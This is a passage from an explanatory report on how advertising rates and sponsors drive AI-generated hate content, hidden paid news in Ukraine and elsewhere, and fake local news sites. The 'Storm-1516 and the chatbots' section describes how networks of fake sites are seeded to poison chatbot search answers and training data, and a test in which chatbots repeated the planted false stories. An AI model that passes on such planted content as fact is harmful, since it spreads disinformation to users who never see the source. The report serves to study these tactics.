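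The academy taught students to choose an audience before a subject. In the training videos, the operator says that political subjects are the most likely to spread quickly and that generated short videos go viral up to ten times faster than other content. He shows students how to ask ChatGPT for trending topics. According to IBTimes UK's *The Rise of AI-Generated Hate*, Sooriyapura steered students toward Britain, recommended immigration as a subject that strongly drives interaction, and saw British pensioners as prime targets.

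More than 90% of the pages and groups carried content about migration, nearly all of it hostile. A few pages also posted pictures that supported immigration, and one page that used to represent a Mexican church switched to generated anti-migrant content. Daily Mirror (2026) reports a similar BBC finding, that many accounts had covered American politics before they turned to immigration in Britain. Like Boris in Veles, who tried Bernie Sanders before settling on Donald Trump, the operators seem to have chosen topics by the size of the audience they drew. On the day of a large anti-migrant rally in London in September 2025, the Sri Lankan operator asked the people running his "UK pages" to report their reach. The network's post about the rally got 8.3 million views.

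Sooriyapura denies wrongdoing and says he does not run disinformation campaigns, according to Frontpage.lk. His income is uncertain. He sells lessons in making money, which gives him good reason to look rich, and some of the $300,000 may have come from students' fees instead of Facebook.

### How Meta's payments changed

The lessons predate the British pages. In 2024, 404 Media's *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* described Hindi videos by Gyan Abhishek, a YouTube instructor who taught viewers to earn money from generated pictures. One picture showed a starving old man covered in insects. Abhishek said Indian viewers were emotional and would like and share such pictures. Another page showed houses shaped like roosters and mushrooms, and its visitors came mostly from the United States. Abhishek explained that American traffic has a high CPM, so a page can earn more from fewer views.

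Abhishek also told viewers that Facebook paid $100 for 1,000 likes, but in the same video he said that a picture with 700 likes "must have earned $100", when at that rate it would have earned $70. The Sri Lankan network's most popular generated image, with 123,000 likes, would have earned $12,300, so either the rate was sales talk or it never applied to posts that large. Gizmodo's *Facebook’s Twisted Incentives Created Its AI Slop Era* cites a more believable figure from 404 Media's investigation, a payment of $431 for a picture of a train made of leaves. It was on a list of payments that one creator showed an interviewer, who remarked that people don't earn that much in a month. Gizmodo adds that other posts earn only a few cents.

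At that time Facebook paid these creators through a bonus program, which it invited consistent posters to join. In October 2024 it released its Content Monetization tool, which pays for long videos, short videos, photos and text posts according to engagement, views and plays.

The tool's rules do apply to the British pages, since posts that discuss immigration in a polarizing or inflammatory way are in a restricted category that may earn less. ISD found that Meta enforced this poorly. The network's lifelike generated images had no AI labels, although Meta's policy calls for them. ISD also found that 56 of the network's pages had bought Facebook ads. One ad that Meta allowed showed an AI-generated Winston Churchill aiming a rifle at Starmer.

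Stricter payment rules would reach only part of the trade. RMIT's *The Repost #10* (2026), a newsletter from an Australian university, reports that most of the fake political accounts aimed at Australians seemed to be run for money. Some used Meta's program, but more sent readers to fake news sites with advertisements. Meta could still limit how many people see those links, but the company that supplies the advertisements, often Google, decides whether the sites earn anything.

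Meta has mostly acted after others found the offending accounts and pages. It deleted the Pakistani creator's Facebook and Instagram accounts after the Bureau reported them, saying they had broken its rules on hate speech, harmful misinformation and inauthentic behavior. It also removed some of the most prolific pages that Full Fact, a British fact-checking organization, had found publishing invented stories about politicians. Reporting pages to Meta does not guarantee their removal, however. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, sent Meta a list of nearly 150 pages with deceptive generated content and about a month later wrote about the matter under the heading "Meta throws in the towel on hoaxes".

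### What the same views would earn at home

In 2025 the minimum wage in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province, was 40,000 rupees a month, or about $140. The Pakistani creator's $1,500 from one page was more than ten times that monthly wage. Sri Lanka's minimum wage that year was 27,000 rupees a month, or about $90, so Sooriyapura's claimed $300,000 would equal more than 250 years of minimum-wage pay.

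The Pakistani creator would have earned less from viewers at home, but the estimated difference depends on the measure. Meta doesn't publish what it pays per view in each country, and the AsterioBid averages quoted earlier don't cover Pakistan. The table therefore uses four comparisons between richer and poorer markets, and assumes his videos would have got the same number of views in both.

| Comparison | Richer market pays | His $1,500 becomes |
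|---|---|---|
| AsterioBid, Britain and India | 2.9 times as much | $520 |
| AsterioBid, Britain and Indonesia | 5.3 times as much | $280 |
| PwC's digital-only checks, mature and emerging markets | 5 to 9 times as much | $170 to $300 |
| Pinterest's revenue per user, Europe and the poorest-paying region | 6.2 times as much | $240 |

Even the lowest of these is a little above the minimum wage, so he might have made a modest living if he had attracted as many viewers in Urdu. Pakistan has more than 200 million people, enough to supply that audience, though many other people are competing for it. He seems able to earn a good income by publishing for Britain.

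The Morning, a Sri Lankan newspaper, quotes the cybersecurity expert Asela Waidyalankara as saying that direct Facebook monetization in Sri Lanka was limited. If Facebook pays few creators there, operators may have to earn money in other ways, such as selling courses.

These earnings figures come from people who succeeded, because reporters look for pages with large followings and instructors show off their best months. The median page in the Canadian network has 11,000 followers, far fewer than Britain Today. Nobody has published the income of a typical student at one of these academies, and many students may never earn back the price of the course.

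### Export work or harm abroad

"Whoever is doing this work is doing it to make an earning," the Pakistani creator told the Bureau, after mentioning the price of petrol and conditions in Pakistan. On this view, he sells labor to customers in a country that pays better, as a call-center worker or freelance programmer in Lahore does. He says he teaches other people for free so that they can earn too. American and British companies have hired cheap labor in the same places for decades, and few people think the workers did wrong by accepting.

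The comparison with call centers works for some material, such as mushroom-shaped houses, invented family dramas and soap opera gossip, which does little harm beyond wasting people's time. It fails when the producer has to mislead the customer. A call center's clients know where it is and what it does, but Sooriyapura's network used invented British addresses, and a page called "Great British People" claimed to be from Yorkshire when its manager was allegedly in Sri Lanka. The advertisers don't know what they are paying for either.

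Financial need also explains only part of what these operators do. Someone with a phone and an AI model can choose among many subjects. Full Fact found pages that attracted readers with made-up stories about politicians being kind, and BeeUp did well with content featuring a tired nurse. These posts are deceptive too, but they don't tell people that their neighbors are invaders. Poverty may explain why a person in Lahore makes videos for strangers in Britain, but it doesn't explain why some of those videos are anti-Muslim. Operators seem to choose that subject because it spreads further. Only Meta knows how much more these videos earn, which would show how hard it is to stop people making them.

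The case that the trade harms individual people abroad is strong. Families had to deal with false reports of a death, and operators made clickbait about a missing teenager. British Muslims saw posts that called Islam a cancer. The Pakistani creator's Starmer video also used a racist term for Pakistanis, so some of its targets had family in his own country.

The effect on political opinion is much less certain. Ten posts from the Sri Lankan network collected 45 million views, and the accounts of two politicians from Reform UK, a right-wing party, shared its content. But a view may last a second, and none of these investigations measured whether anyone changed their mind. The operators also took much of their material from British sources. One image used a photograph from Patriotic Alternative, a British white nationalist movement, and the most popular post showed a real rally. Many people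 who liked that post may already have agreed with it, and some would have found similar posts from British accounts. Emily Darlington, a Labour MP, told the Bureau there was "clearly a market for hate content in the UK".

High advertising rates in richer countries create some of this content, so the operators aren't only moving harm from one country to another. Ngo said that BeeUp passes over countries that pay too little. If Europe became unavailable, it probably wouldn't make as many fake death notices for Vietnamese or Cambodian readers, and it might make none. The role of advertising rates is one reason why Meta and Google can do more about this content than the police in Hanoi or Lahore. Meta already knows where many administrators are. It could stop paying pages that falsely claim to be from Yorkshire without barring honest publishers in poorer countries who write for foreigners under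 their own names.

### What happens to the producers' home markets

A local newsroom could use someone who can spot a popular subject, edit a video quickly and read audience statistics, but it has to pay them out of local advertising. At AsterioBid's Indian rate, a site with five advertisements a page needs about 1.25 million page views a month to earn $1,500, compared with about 435,000 from British readers. An employer in Karachi or Colombo that depends on local readers will find it hard to match pay funded by foreign readers.

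There is almost no evidence that this trade draws people away from journalism, though the argument is plausible. None of the investigations asked how many operators had worked in journalism or would have otherwise. The Pakistani creator said he had no interest in news. BeeUp has about 25 employees in a country of 100 million people. The trade would have to be far larger, or draw heavily on reporters and editors, before newsrooms noticed the loss. They seem more likely to miss translators, video editors and social media managers, but nobody has counted them either.

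Low advertising rates at home may protect local readers. If advertisers paid as much for Vietnamese readers as for Dutch ones, BeeUp would have a reason to produce fake death notices about Vietnamese singers. This protection is weak, though. When one employee can cover three or four countries, adding another takes perhaps a quarter of a person's time, so a company with spare staff time could try publishing in its own language. An election would make this more profitable, since a candidate could pay for posts that advertisers would not. Sri Lankan experts had this worry in mind when The Morning asked them whether the country could detect and prevent a similar operation at home.

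CafeBiz and Kenh14, the Vietnamese sites that published the articles on BeeUp and the missing teenager, both retold investigations by Swedish journalists. The company's office was in Hanoi, but fact-checkers in Sweden, Belgium and the Netherlands did much of the work of exposing it. Two articles are too few to explain why the sites relied on Swedish reporting. Local reporters may lack money or fear trouble, or their editors may have thought that fake news in Swedish was a problem for Swedes. Vietnam did have people able to do the reporting, since the Dutch team reached Ngo through a Vietnamese journalist, Vo Kieu Bao Uyen.

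## Hidden paid stories in Ukraine, and sponsors who generate their own news sites

BeeUp and the Pakistani creator earned money from advertising, so they published for countries where advertising pays well. But a politician or company that wants a particular story in the news will pay for it even in a poor market. Ukrainians call such stories *jeansa*, after the blue jeans that reporters commonly wear. The Institute of Mass Information (IMI), a Ukrainian media watchdog, monitors jeansa on the country's news sites every quarter, according to its *About Us* page. IMI was already counting these stories years before they could be generated with AI.

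### How a sponsor buys a story

In *Cash for Coverage*, Ristow (2010) draws on Katerina Tsetsura, a public relations scholar at the University of Oklahoma, to describe several ways money can reach a newsroom. A source may hand cash to a reporter, or an advertiser may pressure an editor, who then tells the reporter what to write. In Ukraine, Russia and China, a company can also sign a contract with an outlet and pay monthly for an agreed number of articles. A journalist Ristow quotes said that Ukrainian media sold single articles, covers, packages of television news and whole programs.

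Under such a contract, the reporter who writes the story may get nothing extra for it. In the institute's anonymous survey of journalists in September 2023, 13% said the outlets they worked with required them to write covert advertising.

Reliable prices for paid stories in Ukraine are hard to find, since neither buyer nor seller has a reason to publish them. Ristow reports prices from Russia, where a public relations agency sent out a press release about a company that didn't exist. Thirteen publications agreed to run it as a news story, for fees from about $125 to nearly $2,000. With five advertisements a page at AsterioBid's Indian rate, a publisher would need between about 105,000 and 1.7 million page views to earn the same amounts. The test is at least 16 years old, so fees may have changed considerably. Sponsors also pay much more for a large audience. In Peru, the secret police under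 President Alberto Fujimori paid as little as $500 for small stories in a tabloid and $500,000 a month to a television station.

### How the institute recognizes a paid story

The institute's analysts read every news item that a fixed list of websites publishes over a few days and mark the ones that look commissioned, without seeing contracts or payments. The Institute of Mass Information's *Jeansa in online media. Monitoring report for 2nd quarter 2021* (2021) gives many examples. Some are unlabeled advertisements, such as an item about new features in a bank's app, or one that promotes a drug against covid-19 and omits the health warning that drug advertisements must carry. Others promote someone's reputation, like the steady supply of stories about the charity work of Rinat Akhmetov, one of Ukraine's richest men. Political items praise a politician or program and leave out any criticism.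 One headline reported, on the word of an unnamed expert, that President Volodymyr Zelensky's road-building program was repairing a record number of bridges.

Ukrainian law requires outlets to label advertising. The institute's lawyer, Roman Holovenko, reads the rule as covering all advertising, including sponsored articles. During five days of monitoring, the news site Channel 24 ran 15 items that favored Purina pet food without saying that Purina was the sponsor or whether it had influenced the text. The institute counted all 15 as jeansa.

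Some of the stories that look paid for probably aren't. Almost all the items favoring the politician Oleh Lyashko appeared on Segodnya, a site that belonged to Akhmetov, whom the institute links to Lyashko. An owner who wants a politician praised can simply tell the editors. *Between Freedom and Censorship*, from the Stockholm Centre for Eastern European Studies, describes how large domestic business groups dominated the media market before the war and used it in their struggles for political influence. In the second quarter of 2020, 41% of the suspected items favored one party, the Opposition Platform – For Life. A year later, after Ukraine had shut down the media controlled by Viktor Medvedchuk, one of the party's leaders, the party's share was 3.4%. The institute notes that the earlier figure may reflect an owner's censorship more than a market for paid stories.

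The method also misses some commissioned stories, probably including those that quote a critic and sound balanced. The counts are therefore most useful for comparing periods or sites, provided the analysts apply the same standard each time.

### Seven years of counts

The institute's surveys differ in the sites they cover and in what they measure.

| Period | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June 10–14, 2019 | 50 regional sites, 2,500 items | 12% of political items looked paid for, about 1.6% of all items |
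| June 24–28, 2019 | 220 regional sites, 27,610 items | From 0.5% of all items in one region to 13% in another |
| July 2020 | 50 regional sites, 9,575 items | 121 political items, 1.3% of all items |
| April 26–30, 2021 | 18 national sites, over 20,000 items | 335 items of every kind, less than 1.7% |
| November 29–December 1, 2023 | 22 national sites | 117 items, of which 84.3% were commercial |
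| August 14–16, 2024 | 23 national sites | 18% of suspected items were smears |
| Third quarter of 2026 | National sites | 82.5% of suspected items were commercial |

The Institute of Mass Information's figures for political stories that looked paid for, 12% in June 2019 and 1.3% in July 2020, can't be compared directly because they are shares of different totals. In June 2019 the institute found that 13% of regional news dealt with politics and that 12% of this political news looked paid for, or about 1.6% of all news. The 1.3% for July 2020 was already a share of all news. The two surveys also covered different regions, so the small remaining difference is not a good reason to think that paid political stories became rarer.

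Results for single regions can also mislead because they may rest on only a few items. In Sumy, in the northeast, 57% of political items looked paid for in June 2019, but politics made up only 3% of the news there. If each of the ten regions supplied 250 items, Sumy had seven or eight political ones, and the 57% could be four suspect items out of seven.

Two weeks later, with the parliamentary election campaign well under way, the Institute of Mass Information took a much larger sample. In Ternopil region, in the west, 13% of all items looked paid for, compared with 7% in Odesa region and 0.5% in Khmelnytskyi region, which borders Ternopil. Candidates for single-seat districts were the largest group of clients, with 48% of the suspected stories. In Vinnytsia region, more than a third of such stories favored the party of Volodymyr Groysman, a former mayor of the region's capital. Advertising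 rates can't have differed 26-fold between Ternopil and Khmelnytskyi, so the gap is easier to explain by how hard local candidates were competing and which editors were willing to sell.

Sites in the same market differ just as much. In April 2021, two sites, Obozrevatel and Politeka, published 55% of the 335 suspected items, while seven of the 18 sites had none. In late 2023, Obozrevatel still published the most, and ten of 22 sites had none. All of them sold advertising to much the same buyers, except perhaps the public broadcaster and the state news agency, so low advertising income can't be the only reason a site sells space in its news pages.

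### When the advertising disappeared

Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 was nearly a test of the effect of advertising income. CEETV's *IMI* (2025) reports an interview in which Oksana Romaniuk, IMI's director, said that online advertising fell by 92% in the first year. It had not recovered by January 2025, least of all outside the capital, where advertising covered only 3% to 10% of what regional media needed. She said that nearly 90% of Ukrainian media survived thanks to grants and that at least 80% had worked with USAID, the American aid agency. Romaniuk had an interest in stressing the value of grants, because American money helped pay for IMI's own monitoring, but it is easy to believe that advertisers deserted a country under bombardment.

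By the formula for an article's profit, a collapse like this makes a sponsor's fee far more tempting. A site that had earned $1,000 a month from advertising would have been left with $80. A $125 fee, the lowest in the Russian test, would have gone from 12.5% of the site's monthly advertising income to more than 150%. If outlets sold stories mainly because advertising paid so little, hidden paid stories should have become much more common.

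Hidden paid stories in Ukraine seem to have become rarer. The 335 suspected items found in April 2021 amount to 3.7 per site per day, and the 117 that the Institute of Mass Information found in late 2023 amount to 1.8. Part of the fall comes from a change in the list of sites, since the institute had dropped Politeka and added several outlets with strict standards. The 14 sites on both lists averaged 3.5 suspected items a day each in 2021. Even if they had published all 117 items found in 2023, their rate would have been 2.8, so it fell by at least a fifth. The samples are small, covering five days in 2021 and three in 2023, but they don't suggest a surge.

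Several changes happened at the same time, and any of them could hide an effect of low advertising income. Ukraine suspended elections under martial law, so candidates were no longer buying stories in large numbers as they had in 2019. By late 2023 only 15.7% of suspected items were political. Many of the businesses that order jeansa also buy ordinary advertisements, and a company that has lost its factory or its customers cuts both budgets, so sponsors' fees may have fallen along with advertising income. Grants replaced much of the lost income, and they usually came from donors who wanted independent reporting and would have objected to hidden advertising. Romaniuk also said that the five big oligarchs who used to control the media had lost that control.

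The wartime counts in the table come from leading national sites, so they don't cover the regional newsrooms whose advertising income fell furthest and where a small fee would have mattered most.

Grants then shrank too, after the United States suspended USAID's projects in January 2025. In a survey by the Institute of Mass Information, 59.2% of journalists expected catastrophic effects. By August, according to the Kyiv Independent (2025), American funding had ended and many leading publications had downsized or suspended their work. This is a better test of whether low income drives paid stories, because elections were still suspended and advertising was still weak. If it does, the number of paid stories should have risen in 2025 and 2026.

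The newest figures fit that prediction loosely. The Institute of Mass Information's *Covert promotion in Ukraine's online news in 3rd quarter of 2026* (2026) puts commercial clients at 82.5% of suspected items, almost the same as in 2023, and now lists arms manufacturing as a separate category. It also records a growing share of smears, which tripled in six months, according to an Institute headline. But a share can grow because other items disappear, and smears were already increasing before the American cuts. The Institute's *Smear content spikes in Ukraine's online media* reports that they rose from 11% of suspected items in the second quarter of 2024 to 18% in August, after being negligible in 2023.

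Smears may be the only hidden paid stories with no legal substitute, because a businessman who wants to ruin a competitor can't put his name on the story. A bank can pay for a labelled article instead, and in late 2023 the institute noted that more companies were doing so, though often with labels that few readers would notice.

The trade in paid stories may also have followed its audience from the websites that the institute monitors to social media. Internews Ukraine's *Over One-Third of Ukrainians Turn to News Exclusively from Social Media* (2025) reports that 31% of Ukrainians used news websites in 2025, down from 47% in 2015, while 86% got news on social platforms. Telegram, a messaging app with public channels, has many anonymous channels that post about politics. The Institute of Mass Information's *36,8% of expert opinions in Telegram channels have signs of mudslinging* (2025) found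 that 36.8% of posts quoting experts were smears or scandal, up from 16.9% a year earlier. The institute's *8 out of 10 top Telegram channels in Ukraine post mudslinging content* (2026) found that most of the country's biggest channels post attacks on politicians and businesspeople. Some of those attacks may be sincere, but the channels also give sponsors a way to publish attacks without a newspaper.

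### Envelopes in Ghana and Zimbabwe

In Ghana the money usually goes to the reporter. Ristow describes a journalist who finds the equivalent of $20 in a brown envelope inside her press packet and goes back to the office to write about the event. Ghanaian journalists call such a payment *soli*, short for solidarity. In a survey of more than 200 journalists in Ghana and Zambia, almost all said they had engaged in the practice and regarded it as customary.

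Global Press Journal's *When Advertising and Journalistic Integrity Collide, Advertising Usually Wins* describes a Zimbabwean variant, in which people pay reporters to drop unflattering stories. Paul, a freelancer who withheld his surname, said a journalist sometimes approaches the person under investigation and negotiates a price based on the story's size. He earns up to $250 in a good month. The institute's method can't measure this practice, because analysts have no published story to read.

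An outlet's advertising income has a less direct effect here, because it reaches reporters only through their pay. If a publisher earns more from advertising but keeps the difference, reporters have as much reason as before to accept the envelope. Ruby Magosvongwe, chair of the Zimbabwe Media Commission, expects the practice to continue as long as journalists are badly paid. In Ghana, custom seems to matter as well as need, since payments meant to cover travel often go to every reporter in the room.

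Zimbabwe also offers some evidence that advertising income per reader can work against people who pay for silence. Stories that the established papers have dropped often appear on small online sites, because a scandal brings clicks and the clicks bring revenue. The less each click earns, the less a site loses by accepting money to leave the story out. (Advertisers, including governments, can also exert pressure by withdrawing their business.)

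### Building an outlet instead of buying space in one

Jeansa has drawbacks for the sponsor. The editor can refuse the story, raise the price or add a label, and after a day newer items have pushed it far down the page. A sponsor with its own outlet avoids these problems, but a convincing outlet used to need a staff.

American political groups have paid for local news sites. Axios' *Democrats' swing-state local news ploy* (2022) describes at least 51 sites with names like the Milwaukee Metro Times. They mixed local news from other sources and short pieces about local sports teams with slanted articles promoting Democratic candidates. On the conservative side, nonprofits and campaign committees spent $14 million on a single network in 2021 and 2022, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The non-profits and PACs that spent $14 million on the Metric Media*. The network's services included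 Facebook advertisements, robocalls, text messages and printed newspaper delivery. Most of these are ways of reaching people, and generated text doesn't make them cheaper.

The articles that surround political stories now cost almost nothing to produce. WLRN (2026), a public radio station in Miami, investigated the South Florida Standard, a site with invented reporters who had generated portraits and biographies full of Florida clichés. The site took articles from real newsrooms, ran them through AI and published them under the invented reporters' bylines. Its administrators told WLRN that they had not meant to plagiarize. Whatever their purpose, a sponsor could use the same method to surround a few paid stories with a full local news service, using reporting that other newsrooms had paid for.

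The 2026 midterm elections brought more such outlets. One Nation, a group allied with Senate Republicans, operates at least six of them in states with important Senate races, according to Popular Information's *Senate Republicans launch network of fake news sites*. Reporters identified One Nation as the owner through disclosures on the sites' Facebook ads. The domain of one site, the Alaska Navigator, dates from March 20, 2026, but the site carried an article dated January that was added with a tool for filling websites with dummy content. The Markup's *Could this mysterious California news site influence the 2026 election* (2026) covers the California Courier, which published no information about its ownership, although its stated mission on Facebook is "transparency."

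A sponsor choosing between a newspaper and its own site is mainly comparing how many readers each would bring. If the newspaper charges $125 for a story, the same money would buy about 4,200 visits to a generated article on the sponsor's site, at Chris Kane's price of 3 cents a click. The newspaper is the better choice if its story would reach more readers than that. Clicks cost less in poorer countries. If they cost an eighth as much, as Indonesian advertising does compared with American, $125 buys about 33,000 visits, and few regional newspapers could match that for one story. Low advertising rates therefore make newsrooms more likely to accept a fee, but they also make it cheaper for sponsors to do without them.

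The calculation leaves out trust. Readers have some reason to believe an established newspaper, while a site that appeared last month must rely on a plausible name for credibility. That difference is probably why sponsors still buy jeansa on popular sites such as Obozrevatel. A small regional newspaper with few readers and a modest reputation has less to offer sponsors, so its paid stories may be the ones that generated sites replace.

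### Storm-1516 and the chatbots

The largest known operation of this kind is Russian. Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation, runs sites that imitate local newspapers in the United States and Europe. *AI Content Farms Are Growing Fast. Here's What Publishers & Advertisers Risk* (2026), published by Playwire, a company that sells advertising space for publishers, cites NewsGuard's finding that 358 of the 3,006 AI content farms it has identified, about 12%, belong to Storm-1516.

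Sites like these can have an effect even if almost nobody visits them, because chatbots also draw on them. When NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots in July 2024, they repeated Storm-1516's stories 31.75% of the time, according to the national security publication Lawfare. The chatbots treated sites such as the Boston Times and the Flagstaff Post as real local newspapers.

That rate doesn't describe ordinary conversations, because NewsGuard's analysts deliberately asked about false stories they knew were circulating, which few users do on a given day. NewsGuard also sells the kind of ratings that would help a chatbot avoid these sites. The test is more than two years old, a long time for AI models, so it is better evidence that the method can work than of how often it works now.

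In June 2026 iPress.ua's *росія створює мережу фейкових сайтів з пропагандою*, citing Bloomberg, reported a Russian plan for a network of fake sites intended to influence AI in search engines. Companies have similar ambitions. Flynn and Fischer linked part of the growth in AI slop to brands that want chatbots to recommend them.

For the sponsor, this removes the largest remaining cost. A visitor costs 3 cents and may leave after a second, but a chatbot with web search visits for free and passes the story on to users who never see where it came from. A story invented by the sponsor also has an advantage in a search. Nobody else has written about an event that didn't happen, so the sponsor's own sites may be the only results, and ten of them with different names can look like ten newspapers that agree. A fact-check changes this, but only once a fact-checker has noticed the story and published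 in the language of the question. These costs and obstacles have nothing to do with advertising rates, so sponsors can use the method as cheaply in Ukraine or Ghana as in Arizona. (Such pages may also end up in the training data of later models.)

### Similar networks aimed at Ukraine

Most of the well-documented outlets of this kind imitate newspapers in the United States and western Europe. Those regions also have the most researchers and fact-checkers, so the pattern may partly reflect where they have looked.

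Ukraine is the best-documented case among lower-income countries. The European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS) and Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation (CCD) studied Russian efforts from January 2025 to May 2026 to undermine support for Ukraine's accession to the EU. Their *Analytical Report on FIMI Threats* (2026) presents the results (FIMI stands for foreign information manipulation and interference). Melnychenko's *68 websites, 40 Telegram channels and 2,660 sources of propaganda* reports that they found 244,000 posts with 1.39 billion views, from 2,660 sources that showed signs of inauthentic behavior. The sources include state media, anonymous accounts, and outlets that pose as local ones.

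An average post therefore had about 5,700 views, more than the 4,200 visits that $125 buys at Kane's price. But a Telegram view may only mean that someone scrolled past, and one person can account for hundreds of views. The totals also don't separate generated posts from copied or handwritten ones, and Russian state media had many writers before language models existed.

Both bodies behind the study are parties to the conflict it describes and have reason to present the threat as large. Even so, the numbers help explain why a foreign sponsor might build its own channels in Ukraine. Ukraine has blocked Russian state media, and a Ukrainian editor who sold space to Moscow in wartime would risk far more than their reputation. Domestic politicians and businessmen have easier options, since they can buy stories on websites that still sell them or use Telegram channels that carry attacks.

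### AI in the paid stories themselves

Nobody has published a count of how many hidden paid stories AI models wrote, but Ukrainian newsrooms do use AI. In the Institute of Mass Information's *Media professionals report generative AI use and migration to social media*, 80% of the media professionals surveyed named generative AI as a trend of 2025, and the institute's analysts say newsrooms increasingly use it to make up for shortages of staff and money. The use seems modest so far, since most outlets used AI only as a supporting tool in 2025, according to a headline in the institute's *IMI survey* series.

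Using a model probably saves an outlet little money on the paid story itself. In the Russian test, the client supplied the text as a press release, and a company that pays $125 or more for a placement can presumably afford to pay someone to write 300 words. The saving is larger on the ordinary articles around it. It may also be larger for smears, because a client can order twenty versions of an accusation and place each on a different site, and the repetition would be harder to notice than if every site ran the same text.

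Generated text also makes it harder for the institute to identify paid stories. An editor who asks a model to turn a bank's press release into a news item will produce something with all the signs of jeansa, such as praise, a single source and no label, even if nobody paid for it. A model can also make a paid story sound balanced. The number of suspected items could therefore be higher or lower than the number of paid ones. The institute's analysts would need evidence from outside the text, such as contracts, invoices or testimony from journalists like the 13% who admitted in 2023 that their outlets demanded hidden advertising.

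Reading every item on about 20 sites for three days is feasible because the sites stay the same, but it would not work for outlets that a sponsor can create in a week. The institute also publishes a list of outlets that do well on professional standards and carry little covert advertising (18 in the first half of 2026), and it runs a map of recommended regional media with Detector Media. Such lists don't get longer when someone generates another thousand sites, but they depend on people who read Ukrainian and have time to assess each newsroom. Many of the organizations that did this work in Ukraine relied on the same foreign grants as the newsrooms.

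## How revenue shapes reporting: studies from France, the United States and Argentina

Counts of paid stories in wartime Ukraine can't isolate the effect of lost advertising, because too much else changed at the same time. Economists have studied similar questions in places where the causes were somewhat easier to separate.

Together, these studies suggest that advertising from private businesses can fund a newspaper's independence. Where there is little such advertising, a government or another sponsor becomes the main source of revenue. When competitors can copy a story for free, the newsroom that reported it earns less from it, and a sponsor's money becomes harder to refuse.

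The evidence comes from American newspapers of the 1880s, Argentine newspapers around 2000 and French news sites in 2013. None of these markets had machine-generated articles, and only Argentina is an emerging market, so it is not obvious how much of the argument applies to a newsroom in Jakarta or Accra today.

### American newspapers that could afford to leave their party

In 1880, most American newspapers were officially Republican or Democratic, and the affiliation brought in money. Cities had to pay local newspapers to publish new laws, and council members chose the papers. Brooklyn's charter capped these payments to four party newspapers at $100,000, or about $1.5 million in 2000 dollars. In return, the party expected loyalty. When the Detroit Free Press refused to support the Democratic candidate for president in 1872, its editor had to raise capital and buy out one of the owners.

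Petrova (2009), in *Newspapers and Parties*, tested whether newspapers were more likely to be independent of political parties where advertising paid better. The data covered 7,319 newspapers between 1880 and 1885, about a quarter of them independent, and came from an annual directory published by the advertising agency Ayer and Sons. The directory listed each newspaper's declared politics, its circulation and its price for ten lines of advertising for a month. Petrova divided each paper's advertising price by its circulation, which gives a rough early equivalent of the CPM.

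Where a city's advertising rate was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical distance from the average), a newspaper was 2.2 to 5.8 percentage points more likely to be independent, depending on the method. The effect is small for a single year, but advertising grew for decades. Newly founded newspapers followed the same pattern.

Advertising rates might not be the reason papers became independent, since independent papers may have been able to charge more, or a town may have become richer and less partisan at the same time. Petrova therefore looked at Massachusetts, where some cities had restricted outdoor posters and others had restricted handing out handbills and newspapers in the street. Rules against posters pushed advertisers toward newspapers and raised newspapers' advertising rates, while rules against handing out papers lowered them. Neither kind of rule had much to do with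 party politics, and many followed a scandal over a patent-medicine advertisement painted on a rock near Niagara Falls. Cities where the rules raised advertising rates still had more independent papers.

The Massachusetts sample has only 179 observations, or 128 without Boston. A one-standard-deviation rise in advertising rates makes a newspaper 44 to 73 percentage points more likely to be independent if Boston is included and 6 to 10 points if it is not, partly because rates vary far more with Boston in the sample. The result is decent evidence that higher rates make newspapers more independent, but it depends too much on one city to be good evidence of how large the effect is.

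Other results in the paper limit how much advertising can explain. Newspapers in county seats, where county governments sat, were about 22 percentage points less likely to be independent than other papers in the same county, even though these towns were richer and had higher advertising rates. County governments awarded printing contracts, and a rich patron nearby seems to have mattered more than a fairly large difference in advertising rates. There were also fewer independent papers in 1880 and 1884, when parties were fighting presidential elections.

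Newspapers also gave up independence almost as often as they adopted it, with 280 going from partisan to independent during these years and 259 going the other way. Most of those that switched had low circulation beforehand, and many had started out independent and joined a party after a year or two. Ayer's directory records only the affiliation each paper declared, so it doesn't show whether an independent paper took a businessman's money or a party paper employed good reporters.

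### Front pages and government advertising in Argentina

Governments also buy ordinary advertisements, such as those for vaccination campaigns or calls for bids on a contract, and officials can favor newspapers they like when placing them. *Government Advertising and Media Coverage of Corruption Scandals* (Di Tella and Franceschelli, 2011) compared this spending with front-page coverage in Argentina's four main newspapers, Clarín, La Nación, Página 12 and Ámbito Financiero. For every day from April 1998 to December 2007, a research assistant measured the share of each front page that dealt with corruption in the sitting national government. There were 101 scandals, and more than half appeared in only one of the four papers.

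The Argentine nonprofit Poder Ciudadano obtained the spending figures from the government through a formal request. The figures began in 2000, so the researchers estimated earlier months by measuring government advertisements in each paper on two random days a month.

In months when an Argentine newspaper received 0.26 million pesos (one standard deviation) more government advertising than usual, it gave 0.23 of a front page less to government corruption. The comparison is within one newspaper under one president, so governments' preference for advertising in friendly papers doesn't fully explain the result. That preference did matter, and allowing for it cut the estimate by more than half. An earlier version of Di Tella and Franceschelli's paper put the reduction at 0.31 of a front page. With a separate time trend for each pairing of newspaper and president, the reduction falls to about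 0.14 and is only marginally significant.

Government advertising was associated more with smaller stories about scandals than with missing ones. Newspapers that received more of it did not clearly break fewer scandals or take longer to report those that others had broken. Government advertising was also unrelated to coverage of scandals in the police, the church or the trade unions, so editors had not lost interest in wrongdoing in general.

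Di Tella and Franceschelli claim only a correlation between government advertising and corruption coverage. Officials may dislike placing their advertisements next to corruption stories, whether or not this influences editors. The correlation was statistically significant under only one of the four presidents, Néstor Kirchner, and in only two of the four papers when the researchers analyzed each separately. But Kirchner's presidency supplied nearly half of the data, so the other presidencies may have been too short for a significant correlation to appear.

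### What a lost reader costs

A newspaper that hides a scandal can lose sales. At Clarín and La Nación, the two papers with circulation data, each additional front page of corruption coverage in a month was associated with about 1.8 million more copies sold. Treating the correlations as causal, Di Tella and Franceschelli calculated that 1.15 million pesos of government advertising would remove one front page of scandal coverage a month, while the newspaper would lose 2.07 million pesos in sales. The exchange would make financial sense only if the paper saved at least half a peso on each copy it didn't print.

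Where advertising rates are low, a free website loses much less revenue than a newspaper when it annoys a reader. A newspaper copy cost 1.15 pesos on average, or about 38 US cents at the exchange rate that followed Argentina's devaluation in 2002. A page view with five advertisements at AsterioBid's Indian rate brings in 0.12 cents. The two aren't quite equivalent, because a copy contains many stories and a website visitor may open several pages, but the price of the copy is more than 300 times the revenue from the page view.

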